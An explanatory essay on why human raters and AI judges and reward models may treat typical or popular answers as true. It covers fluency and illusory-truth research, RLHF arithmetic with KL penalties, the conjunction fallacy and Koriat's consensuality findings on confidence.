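# Typicality mistaken for truth by human and model judges

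## What typicality, truth and judging mean

People judging whether an answer is correct tend to favour what is familiar, predictable or widely believed, and they can mistake these qualities for accuracy. For example, many people will say that the capital of Pennsylvania is Philadelphia, when it is Harrisburg. Language models now do a good deal of this judging too, and may make the same mistake.

McCoy (2018), in *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, describes experiments, run with Drazen Prelec and Sebastian Seung, in which people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes. McCoy's explanation is that they remember a large, historic city in that state and conclude that it must be the capital. The minority who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Both groups were about equally confident, so someone who knew no American geography could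 not have told from the votes or the voters' confidence that the majority was wrong. Most of the same people correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

### Wording, content and popularity

Typicality is how close something is to the usual case of its kind. For an answer to a question, that can mean ordinary wording, ordinary content, or popularity.

Wording is the easiest to isolate. "Spending a lot of money" and "disseminating so much currency" mean nearly the same thing, but Zettlemoyer's lecture slides, *NLP and LMs*, give the everyday phrase a probability of about one in a billion and the stilted phrase a probability a million times lower. Content is what the answer claims about the world. The answer "Philadelphia" has ordinary content because a big, famous city seems like the sort of place that would be a capital. Popularity is how many people give the answer, and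 the most popular answer is the consensus, whether or not it is correct.

Common wording, popularity and ordinary content often go together, which makes them easy to confuse, but an answer can have one without the others. "The capital of Pennsylvania is Erie" is plainly worded, but almost nobody would give that answer. A writer could put the consensus answer in words that nobody uses. Popular answers can also have odd content. For example, most people know that the platypus lays eggs, although egg-laying is very unusual in a mammal. So if judges mark down answers that an experimenter has rewritten in stranger words, this shows how they respond to wording, but not whether they would mark down a plainly worded minority answer.

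### Liking, trusting and judging true

A person can like an answer, trust whoever gave it, or judge it true. Liking doesn't require truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models with human judgments, illustrates this with two short AI-written poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can prefer either poem without being wrong in the way that someone can be wrong about who the president of the United States is. Trust applies to a source and usually outlasts any one answer. A student may trust a geography teacher and still notice when the teacher wrongly answers "Philadelphia". People also accept as true many claims that they dislike, from sources that they distrust.

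Evidence about one of these verdicts therefore doesn't settle another. If people find familiar sentences more pleasant to read, they may or may not also believe them more, and pleasantness ratings can't show which. The verdicts may share a cause, and the usual candidate is processing fluency, which is how easy a statement feels to take in. But researchers still have to measure its effect on each verdict separately.

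### Which answers can reveal the error

Crossing typicality with truth gives four kinds of answer. If popularity is the measure of typicality, state capitals supply an example of each:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Columbia is the capital of South Carolina | Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania |
| Atypical | Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania | Erie is the capital of Pennsylvania |

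A judge who accepts whatever is typical and a judge who accepts whatever is true would both accept Columbia and reject Erie. They would disagree only about Philadelphia, a typical falsehood, and Harrisburg, an atypical truth, so only answers of these two kinds can show which judge is which. A test with few such answers will make the first judge look accurate. If 45 of 100 answers are like Columbia, 45 are like Erie, five are like Philadelphia and five are like Harrisburg, the first judge scores 90% while getting all ten of the informative answers wrong.

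A wrong verdict on Philadelphia doesn't prove that the judge is biased, because the judge may not know any better. McCoy says explicitly that flawed reasoning need not explain the majority's mistake, since someone who knows only that Philadelphia is large and historic has made a sensible guess. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe how every respondent can reason correctly from the information they have while the majority still gets the answer wrong. This happens when shallow information is widespread and only a few people have the better information, which points the other way.

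Typicality bias means giving typicality more weight in a judgment than it deserves as evidence, given what else the judge knows. A person who guesses from memory that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania makes a popular error but may not have this bias. A grader shows the bias if they have an atlas open at the right page and still mark Harrisburg as doubtful because it sounds wrong. How much weight is too much depends on how often typical answers to that sort of question are true.

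The term also has a different use in research on language models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, define typicality bias as "the human tendency to prefer more typical text", which is a claim about what people like. They tested it on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness, by comparing answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. This test can detect a preference for typical text beyond judged correctness, but it can't detect whether raters mark typical answers as more correct than they are, because it takes the correctness ratings as given.

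### The judges

In AI development, human raters, reward models and model judges do most of the judging. Human raters usually see two answers to the same question and say which is better, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". They may instead rate a single answer from one to five. On Lambert's sample scale, a five means the answer is "correct, clear, and notably helpful", so a single number combines truth with clarity and helpfulness. The recorded choices and ratings are called preference data.

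A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained on preference data to score answers. In the standard form, the score estimates how likely raters are to choose one answer over another. For reasoning tasks, developers sometimes train a variant on answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect" instead. Its score estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on where the labels came from.

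A model judge is a language model that receives a question, one or more answers, and written instructions for grading them. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an influential chatbot test, which list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. Because accuracy is one of six factors, a verdict in favor of an answer is weak evidence that the judge rated it as more accurate.

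Cost explains much of the appeal of model judges. Lambert estimates that a single comparison costs a dollar or more from a human, sometimes above ten, and under a cent from a model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while model-generated data have little noise and more bias. If that is right, a model judge's lean towards typical answers would be especially troublesome, because a lean that recurs in every comparison doesn't cancel out in a large dataset the way individual raters' quirks partly can.

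### Log-likelihood and perplexity

To study typicality across thousands of answers, researchers usually measure it with a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In an example from Minneker's *N-gram Language Models* (2026), the word after "The students opened their" has a 0.35 probability of being "books", 0.22 of being "laptops" and 0.0001 of being "refrigerator". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. This product quickly becomes tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is never above zero. A value closer to zero means a more predictable text.

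Longer texts generally have lower log-likelihoods simply because each extra word multiplies in another number below one. Perplexity corrects for length. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives the formula for a text of $N$ words as the $N$th root of the inverse of its probability:

$$\text{perplexity} = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N}$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among five words at each step. Low perplexity means predictable text. (Current models actually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

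Suppose a small model has learned from text in which the Pennsylvania mistake is common. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, two possible answers compare like this:

| Answer | Probability of each word | Probability of the answer | Log-likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Philadelphia | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 1.71 |
| It is Harrisburg | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 3.68 |

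The false answer is ten times as probable and has the lower perplexity. The two answers differ only in the name of the city, so the whole gap comes from how often each name appears in that position in the training text. In Zettlemoyer's pair of phrases about money, the meaning is nearly constant and the gap comes from wording. Log-likelihood combines typical content with typical wording, and it also reflects popularity to the extent that people write down what they believe. Zhang and colleagues use it as a stand-in for typicality, which is reasonable, but we can't tell from a judge's preference for high-likelihood answers which kind of typicality is responsible. High likelihood isn't simply a sign of error, since training text also contains many true statements. Zettlemoyer lists "a repository of knowledge", followed by a question mark, among the roles that language models play.

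### How preferences train a model

Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers start with a model that can only continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions reliably. Next, they collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to adjust the language model through reinforcement learning.

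The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Suppose that seven out of ten raters prefer "It is Philadelphia" to "It is Harrisburg". If that were the only pair in the data, training would push the gap between the two answers' scores towards the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85, because at that gap the formula gives 70%. Which city is actually the capital affects the scores only through what the raters know. Even a careful rater's choice is limited evidence that an answer is true. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often incorrect, because raters pick the best of the answers offered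 and all of them may be wrong.

During reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Taken too far, this breaks the model. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and tidy mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The training objective becomes

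$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained model} \,\|\, \text{reference model})$$

KL here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. To estimate it, developers sample answers from the trained model, take each answer's log-likelihood under that model, subtract its log-likelihood under the reference model, and average the results. The penalty is heavy when the trained model often gives answers that the reference model would rarely have given. The number $\beta$ sets its strength. (Another common method, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the separate reward model and pursues the same objective directly from the pairs of answers.)

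This objective has an exact best solution, in which the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. So an answer's starting typicality carries over into the trained model, and the reward can only scale it up or down.

In the invented example, Philadelphia starts out ten times as likely as Harrisburg. With $\beta$ at 1, if seven in ten raters prefer Philadelphia, its lead grows to about 23 to 1. If seven in ten instead prefer Harrisburg, the correct answer, Philadelphia's lead shrinks only to about 4 to 1, and the trained model still gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. Harrisburg would draw level only if ten in eleven raters chose it. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 weakens the penalty, so the raters' preferences have a much larger effect. If seven in ten prefer Harrisburg, it ends up almost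 480 times as likely as Philadelphia. If seven in ten prefer Philadelphia, it ends up nearly 48,000 times as likely as Harrisburg.

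## Why familiar and ordinary things seem true to people

A sentence is easier to take in if the reader has seen it before, if the print is clear or if the wording rhymes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether this ease, called processing fluency, also makes a sentence seem more likely to be true. It does, though usually only slightly. Typical things are generally easy to process, so fluency could explain why typical answers seem true. But most of the experiments varied ease directly and did not vary typicality, so the explanation also needs evidence that typicality itself affects people's judgments.

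### Repetition, print and rhyme

In *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked people to rate how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered topics such as politics, sports and the arts, and all were plausible claims that few college students would know anything about. People gave their ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, and only some of the statements appeared in every session. Over the three sessions, people became more inclined to believe the repeated statements, whether these were true or false, while their ratings of the other statements did not change.

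People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. It is called illusory because the experimenter decides which statements to repeat, so repetition gives no information about whether a statement is correct.

Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, measured how repetition affects belief over a month, with 567 people in the analysis. Participants first sorted trivia statements by topic. They then rated a mix of these and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true), immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements averaged 4.52 and new ones 4.14. The gap shrank with time but remained after a month. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so repetition made unsure people slightly more inclined to believe a statement but seldom convinced them outright.

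Henderson and colleagues reproduce figures from a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, in which the gap between truth ratings of repeated and new statements had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.43 to 0.49, depending on the delay. Cohen's $d$, often used to compare effects across studies, is the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.45 means that a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

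Ignorance only partly explains why familiar statements seem true. Someone who doesn't know whether lithium is the lightest metal has little to go on besides familiarity. But Henderson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which familiarity still had this effect on people who knew the right answer, and so didn't need the cue, and on people the experimenter had warned to avoid the effect.

People might also remember hearing a statement and take that as a reason to believe it. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes an experiment by Begg and colleagues (1992) that tested this explanation against one based on how easy a statement is to process. Participants heard half of the statements from a man and half from a woman, and were told that everything one speaker said was true and everything the other said was false.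 Anyone who later remembered hearing a statement from the unreliable speaker should have rated it less true than a new statement. Instead, participants judged the statements labeled false to be true more often than new ones. Begg and colleagues concluded that people had forgotten who said what, but that the statements still felt easier to process because they had heard them before.

A statement that is easy to read can seem truer even to people who have never seen it before. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile," half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in colors that were easier to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the easier statements true more often than chance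 and the harder ones true at chance level. The effect was small, with a $d$ of about 0.13, which amounts to a 54% chance that the easier statement gets the higher rating. In *Truth by Repetition … without repetition*, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach (2021) note that ease on its own typically has a smaller effect than repetition. So repetition probably works through something more than ease.

Rhyme is closer to the kind of feature that distinguishes one written answer from another. Familiar proverbs are a poor test of whether rhyme makes a statement seem true, because people may reason that a saying must have survived for a reason. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) report that American students judge the saying that opposites attract to be more accurate than unfamiliar sentences making the same claim, such as "People with divergent interests and personalities tend to be drawn to one another".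 The saying keeps its reputation despite contrary evidence and despite an equally familiar proverb that contradicts it, "Birds of a feather flock together".

For their main experiment, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh collected 30 rhyming aphorisms that neither they nor their participants knew. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, they made a second version of each by replacing the last word with a synonym, so that "Caution and measure will win you treasure" became "Caution and measure will win you riches". Their paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), reports that people judged the rhyming originals to describe human behavior more accurately. The advantage shrank when the researchers cautioned people to separate the poetry of a saying from its content. Rhyme therefore seems easier to correct for than repetition, perhaps because readers can hear a rhyme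 but not an earlier exposure.

Ease makes a statement seem true when it is greater than people expect. Stump, Rummel and Voss (2021), in *Is it all about the feeling?*, cite work by Dechêne and colleagues in which repetition raised belief only when repeated and new statements appeared in the same list. Reber and Unkelbach describe a memory experiment by Whittlesea and Williams that supports the same idea. Participants read real words, nonsense words that are easy to pronounce (such as HENSION) and nonsense words that aren't (such as STOFWUS). Later they wrongly remembered having seen new easy nonsense words more often than new real words, although the real words were easier to read. Readers expect real words to be easy, but when a nonsense word is easy they look for a reason, and the obvious one is that they have seen it before. Human raters who compare two answers side by side also see a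 mixture, so any difference in ease between the answers could affect their judgment.

### When ease counts against a statement

Unkelbach (2007) showed that the link between how easy a statement is to process and how true it seems isn't fixed. This conflicts with one explanation of why familiar and ordinary things seem true, which is that ease feels good and the good feeling influences whatever people are judging. If that were so, easy statements would always seem truer, because truth is a good quality in a statement.

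In an experiment described by Reber and Unkelbach, participants first trained on statements of known truth, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." For some participants, all the true statements were in easy-to-read, high-contrast print and all the false ones in low-contrast print. For others, this was reversed. Everyone then judged obscure claims, such as ones about how cactuses reproduce, again in easy or difficult print. Participants who had seen the true statements in easy print during training judged claims in easy print true more often, as usual. Those who had seen the false statements in easy print judged claims in difficult print true more often.

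After learning from print contrast that easy-to-read statements tend to be false, people also judged repeated statements more likely to be false. They must have learned something about ease in general, since a rule about colors wouldn't have applied to repetition. But the two sources of ease aren't fully interchangeable. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that people had more trouble learning to link ease with falsehood from repetition than from contrast.

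Unkelbach argues that people learn from experience that statements that are easy to process tend to be true, and that they can learn otherwise in settings where this fails. Readers of murder mysteries, for example, learn to expect that the obvious suspect is innocent. Experiments by Skurnik and colleagues support this explanation: participants treated familiarity as a sign of truth if they believed that most familiar statements were true, and as a sign of falsehood if they believed that most were false.

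*Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020) relied on what people already believe about social media, where false stories spread widely, rather than training its participants. They read 20 statements for two and a half seconds each, then judged those 20 and 20 new ones. In the larger of two similar experiments, 152 people judged whether each statement had been used as fake news on social media. In a separate experiment, 200 people judged either whether each statement was true or whether it was false. The table shows how often people answered yes and what three theories predicted.

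| Question | Yes, new statements | Yes, repeated statements | Prediction if ease feels good | Prediction if ease strengthens any "yes" | Prediction if context gives ease its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | 51% | 69% | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Is it false? | 48% | 40% | Fall or no change | Rise | Fall or no change |
| Has it been used as fake news on social media? | 41% | 56% | Fall or no change | Rise | Rise |

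Only the last theory fits all three rows, but the fake-news row is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants were asked whether each statement "has been previously used" as fake news. People who find a statement familiar have some reason to think it has been in circulation, whether or not they believe it, so they could answer yes because of "previously used" and give little thought to "fake". Whether the statements were actually true also made no reliable difference to the answers. Unkelbach's training experiment avoids this problem because its participants judged truth throughout, so the case for a learned link rests mainly on that experiment.

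People evidently also treat repetition itself as a reason to believe a statement, even if they have felt no extra ease themselves. Mattavelli and colleagues had one group go through the usual procedure of reading statements and later rating them. Another group saw the statements only once, each with a note saying whether it had appeared in an earlier phase that other participants had supposedly completed. Over two experiments, real repetition raised judged truth with a $d$ of 0.42, and a note saying that a statement had appeared earlier raised it with a $d$ of 0.18. The smaller figure needs some caution, because the instructions told the second group to answer as they would have if they had really seen the statements before, so some of them may have been reporting a theory about how repetition affects people.

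The reversals also don't rule out a role for pleasant feelings. Stump and colleagues told some participants, falsely, that hidden images flashed between statements could be affecting their mood. These participants showed a smaller illusory truth effect than the others, presumably because they attributed a faint good feeling to the images rather than to the statement. In an earlier experiment with 97 students, briefly flashing a sad face before each judgment also weakened the effect, but only when a week had passed since the first reading.

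So people seem to use ease as a cue, and they usually interpret it as a sign of truth. Training can change that interpretation, but Unkelbach's participants kept using the cue. After training on false claims that were easy to read, they still let print color sway their judgments of claims about cactuses, but in the opposite direction. A judge of answers trained this way would exchange a bias towards typical answers for a bias towards odd ones, and would be no more accurate unless odd answers were true more often.

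### From repeated statements to similar ones

An answer can be typical without repeating anything the judge has read, as long as it resembles what they have read. Reber and Unkelbach point to evidence that resemblance alone can make something easier to process. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules. Afterwards, they could judge whether new strings followed the rules with better than chance accuracy. Buchner (1994) then presented new strings behind a black mask that gradually dissolved, and found that people identified strings sooner when they followed the rules and so were typical of the ones seen earlier.

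If people can't tell why a statement is easy to take in, they may mistake a typical statement for a familiar one and believe it for that reason. Typicality would be a poor guide to truth even for someone who had only ever read true statements. A person who has read a hundred true sentences linking Philadelphia with Pennsylvania may find "Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania" very easy to take in, although the capital is Harrisburg. In 2010, Reber and Unkelbach couldn't say whether people do believe statements because they are typical, citing "a lack of findings on similarity and judged truth".

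*Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) cites work by Arkes and colleagues, from around 1990, in which people rated new statements as truer when they had recently read about the topic. It also cites a finding that people think a concept is a better answer to a trivia question after the experimenter has brought related ideas to mind. This is close to the Philadelphia mistake, in which the city most strongly associated with the state seems the best answer.

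More recent experiments have separated wording from meaning. Another team led by Silva found that reading a statement raised belief in a paraphrase that shared very few of its words. If ease caused this, the ease came from the idea. The same team found that reading a statement lowered belief in a reworded contradiction of it, even though the contradiction was about the same things. Unkelbach and Rom (2017) found this too. In their study, people responded faster to contradictions of statements they had read than to entirely new statements, but judged the contradictions less true. A simple link between ease and truth can't explain this, because the contradictions were easier to process.

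These last two experiments had small samples (45 and 89 people). Mikell and Powell also point out that neither team warned participants during the first reading that some statements might be false. Participants could reasonably have assumed that a psychologist was showing them facts, and then rejected whatever conflicted with those facts.

Mikell and Powell therefore ran three larger experiments in which people knew from the start that statements could be false. They wrote 24 pairs of claims about history, each with a false premise and a second claim that the premise either implied or ruled out. One premise was that the Tour de France has been held every year since 1903, which implies the false claim that the race went on during the world wars. Another was that no US astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which rules out the true claim that the space shuttle Columbia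 disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Readers can notice this conflict only if they work out that the shuttle had a crew, that the crew would have died, and that 2003 came after 1986.

If reading about a subject makes all related claims seem truer, people who had read a premise should give higher ratings to a second claim, whether the premise implies it or rules it out. If people instead draw conclusions from what they read, even without a reason to believe it, they should rate implied claims higher and ruled-out claims lower. The statistical model estimated the two effects separately. The brackets give 95% credible intervals.

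| What participants did with the premises | General lift for related claims | Shift in the direction that the premise implied |
|---|---|---|
| Judged whether they were true or false | 0.07 (−0.09 to 0.23) | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) |
| Rated how interesting they were | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.29) | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) |
| Chose the more believable of two | 0.12 (−0.01 to 0.24) | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) |

The effects are measured on the model's underlying belief scale. For rough comparison, when the researchers told a separate group that the premises were facts, reading them moved ratings of the second claims by about 0.35 in the misleading direction. The shift towards what the premise implied was clearly above zero in the second experiment and only just above it in the other two. The estimated general lift was positive in all three experiments, but each interval includes zero.

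This comes closest to answering the question from 2010, but the answer is mixed. A claim's fit with something people have read adds more to their belief in it than a shared subject, which adds little or nothing, and fit helps even when people had no reason to believe what they read. However, Mikell and Powell deliberately chose pairs with little overlap in concepts to keep ease from affecting the results. A claim that closely resembles a known one might therefore still gain from the resemblance, as the paraphrase result suggests.

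A theory from Unkelbach and Rom could explain both the lift and the drop. As Stump and colleagues summarize it, people process a statement more fluently when it brings to mind many related items from memory and those items are consistent with one another. A contradiction also brings many items to mind, but they conflict with it. On this view, a typical answer seems true because it agrees with much of what a person remembers, including things they read somewhere but never had grounds to accept.

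### Typical faces

In *What Is Typical Is Good*, Sofer, Dotsch and colleagues (2015) varied the typicality of faces directly. They had people rate a series of faces that ran through a typical face, made by averaging many photographs, towards a highly attractive one. Attractiveness ratings kept rising past the typical face, but trustworthiness ratings peaked near it and then fell. The two ratings go together in most collections of faces, which had hidden this difference. People are therefore unlikely to trust typical faces only because they find them attractive.

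What is typical depends on where a person lives. *For Your Local Eyes Only*, a follow-up by Sofer, Dotsch and colleagues (2017), used this difference in experiments in Japan and Israel. Participants judged faces ranging from the typical Japanese face to the typical Israeli one, and each group trusted its own typical face more. In a second experiment, the faces varied from unattractive to attractive within one culture, and participants' trust in faces from their own culture again peaked near the typical one. Favoritism towards one's own group could explain the first result but not the second, because all of those faces belonged to the group. When participants judged faces from the other culture, they relied partly on attractiveness, the Japanese participants more so, perhaps because they had a weaker sense of what was typical there.

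In *From likely to likable*, Ryali, Goffin and colleagues (2020) fitted a statistical model to face images and compared each face's log-likelihood, a measure of typicality that researchers also apply to text, with people's ratings. Perceived trustworthiness rose in a straight line with log-likelihood. Because the scale is logarithmic, each halving of a face's probability went with the same drop in perceived trustworthiness.

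Their explanation is a version of the fluency account. In Claude Shannon's theory of information, the most efficient code gives an item of probability $p$ a length of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so an item with a probability of one in eight takes three bits and one with a probability of one in 1,024 takes ten. If the brain stores faces efficiently, typical faces take less effort to represent, and people like what takes less effort. The same model can explain why people find a mixed-race face less attractive when they first have to classify it by race. Typicality is always relative to a kind, and here the task determines the kind. A face can be typical among faces in general but atypical on the few features that matter for the classification.

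Perceived attractiveness also rose with log-likelihood in this study, whereas Sofer and colleagues found that the most attractive faces differed considerably from the typical face. The two studies used different faces and different measures of typicality, but their findings on trust agree. Participants did not judge whether claims were true in either study.

### Resemblance taken for probability

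In the conjunction fallacy, people judge what is true, or at least probable, and make a logical error. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and as a student cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second.

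It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A) \le P(A)$$

Suppose 1,000 women fit Linda's description, 20 of them are bank tellers, and 18 of those 20 are active feminists. A bet on "bank teller" would win for 20 of the women and a bet on "feminist bank teller" for only 18, even though most of the tellers are feminists.

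Tversky and Kahneman argued that people answer an easier question than how probable each description is. They judge how well Linda resembles the typical member of each group, which Tversky and Kahneman called judging by representativeness. Linda is nothing like a typical bank teller but quite like a typical feminist, so "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" even though it is less likely to be true. A description that fits better is usually also more probable, because typical members of a group are also the common ones, so it takes a specially built example to show that people are relying on resemblance.

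Critics have objected that people may be misunderstanding the question rather than probability. A reader who sees both options might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller but not a feminist, which would make the other option a sensible choice. Tversky and Kahneman anticipated this and tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Fewer people made the error, but more than half still did. So misreading explains some of the 85%, and resemblance explains most of the rest.

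In the fallacy, people accept a claim too readily because it fits. The opposite error, doubting a true claim because it doesn't fit, would hurt a correct but unusual answer. In *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) looked for this error among people who check records for mistakes. Their 51 participants were mostly technical workers such as data scientists, software engineers and analysts. In one task, participants saw a small table of people, modeled on the Canadian census, and flagged any record they thought incorrect or suspicious. Two of the records were valid but unusual. The researchers' examples of such records include a high earner with no education beyond school and a woman working in construction.

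Of the 51 participants, 31 (61%) mistakenly flagged at least one of the two unusual records. They were confident, with a median rating of 5, compared with 4 for the whole sample. The researchers had assumed that at most 10% of careful people would do so. People in data-focused jobs did somewhat better and senior staff somewhat worse, but the groups were too small for either difference to mean much.

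The 10% figure is an assumption. A better comparison would be how often the same people flagged ordinary records, since people looking for errors will probably flag a few of those too. The instructions also asked for anything "suspicious", and an odd record can deserve a second look even if it turns out to be right, because real errors often look odd too. Flagging a record for checking does little harm compared with deleting or "correcting" it, which this task didn't involve.

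In one of the study's two other tasks, which concern appearance more than content, 29 of the 51 participants (57%) flagged a valid record whose only peculiarity was its format, such as "BACHELORS" in capitals or an income written as 61000. That is nearly the same rate as for the unusual people, but it may not mean that odd form and odd content raise equal suspicion. Data cleaners are supposed to fix inconsistent formatting, so many participants may have flagged the record for that reason.

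In the other task, 24 participants (47%) said that records for "Li Wei" and "Wei Li" belonged to one person. The jobs were HR Manager and People Operations Lead, and the salaries were $72,000 and $71,000, so a careful person could easily conclude that this was one employee with an updated job title. AbdElazim and colleagues count the answer as an error caused by superficial resemblance, because the jobs and salaries differ. The unusual but valid records are better evidence, because the researchers knew they were valid and most participants still marked at least one as doubtful.

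## Why confidence follows the popular answer

In experiments going back to the 1970s, Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has found that a person's confidence in an answer rises with the number of other people who would give the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Koriat calls this the consensuality principle. On this view, confidence is usually a good sign of accuracy only because the popular answer is usually right. Asking people for confidence ratings and ignoring the hesitant answers would therefore not reliably remove answers that are popular but wrong.

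### Guessing words in unknown languages

The principle grew out of a 1975 study in which Koriat gave people pairs of opposites from unfamiliar languages, such as the Chinese words "chou" and "mei", and asked them which word meant "beautiful" and which meant "ugly". ("Mei" means "beautiful".) They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance, perhaps because certain sounds suit certain meanings in many languages. They also rated each answer from 1, for a wild guess, to 4, for one reasonably likely to be right. Accuracy rose with these ratings, from 54% to 66%. As Koriat (2008) recounts in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, it was hard to see how people who had never heard a language could tell which of their guesses about it were correct.

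Koriat suspected that people couldn't tell when their guesses were right. Most guesses were right, so the correct match was usually also the popular one, and confidence might have been following popularity. For a 1976 study of 100 people, Koriat therefore chose 85 word pairs, including many on which most people were likely to guess wrong. People who chose the majority's match were more confident than those who didn't, whether that match was right or wrong. Where opinion was split, confidence was unrelated to being right. The gap between majority and minority answers was small, with average confidence of 2.53 and 2.31, but the majority was more confident on 71 of the 85 pairs and less confident on only 12.

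### The 2008 experiment

Koriat also tested the principle on general knowledge questions, whose answers people can know, unlike the meanings of words in a language they have never met. He gave 41 psychology students 105 questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Judy Garland or Greta Garbo played Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The students chose an answer and rated the chance that they were right, from 50% for a guess to 100%, while a computer timed their choices. After a short break, they answered all the questions again. Koriat had deliberately included misleading questions, and the share of students who answered a question correctly ranged from 10% to 100%.

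Koriat then sorted the questions by the students' answers. If at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, which would rarely happen through guessing, the question counted as consensually correct or consensually wrong, depending on whether that answer was right. All other questions were non-consensual.

| | Consensually correct | Consensually wrong | Non-consensual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 35 | 13 | 57 |
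| Average confidence in correct answers | 80% | 66% | 65% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 67% | 70% | 64% |
| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.47 | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Faster answers | Correct | Wrong | No difference |

The correlation here is gamma, which is calculated for each student from every pair of questions where they got one right and one wrong. It is based on how often the student was more confident about the one they got right, leaving out ties. A gamma of 0.47 means that this happened in about 74% of pairs. A gamma of −0.24 means that it happened in only 38%, so on the consensually wrong questions, the answers that students were less confident about were more likely to be right. The students' average confidence on these questions was 69%, and they got 23% of them right.

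Students also reached the popular answer faster, whether it was right or wrong, and in all three classes they were more confident in answers they had reached quickly. When asked the same question again, they were more likely to repeat a majority answer (86%) than a minority answer (77%). Koriat found the same pattern among students who knew more and those who knew less.

An answer's popularity doesn't fully explain people's confidence in it. Koriat matched the 13 questions that most students got wrong with 13 that most got right, by majorities of about the same size. Students were more confident in the majority answer than in the minority answer by 15.8 percentage points when the majority was right, but by only 4.8 points when it was wrong. Being right evidently added to confidence, probably because some people know the answer. Most students thought the capital of Australia was Sydney, but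 one who had lived there was completely certain that it was Canberra.

### The self-consistency model

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) explains how confidence could follow popularity even if people never think about what others would say. In this model, a question brings to mind a handful of considerations, which may be facts, associations or vague hunches. Each favors one of two answers, and the person chooses the answer that more of them favor. The person then judges how sure they are by how well the considerations agreed, without going back over them. If nearly all of them favored the same answer, the person feels sure.

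Confidence follows the popular answer because people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. When most of the pool favors one answer, most people choose that answer, and most of what comes to mind supports it. A person arrives at the minority answer only by drawing an unusual sample from the pool, and such samples tend to include considerations for both answers.

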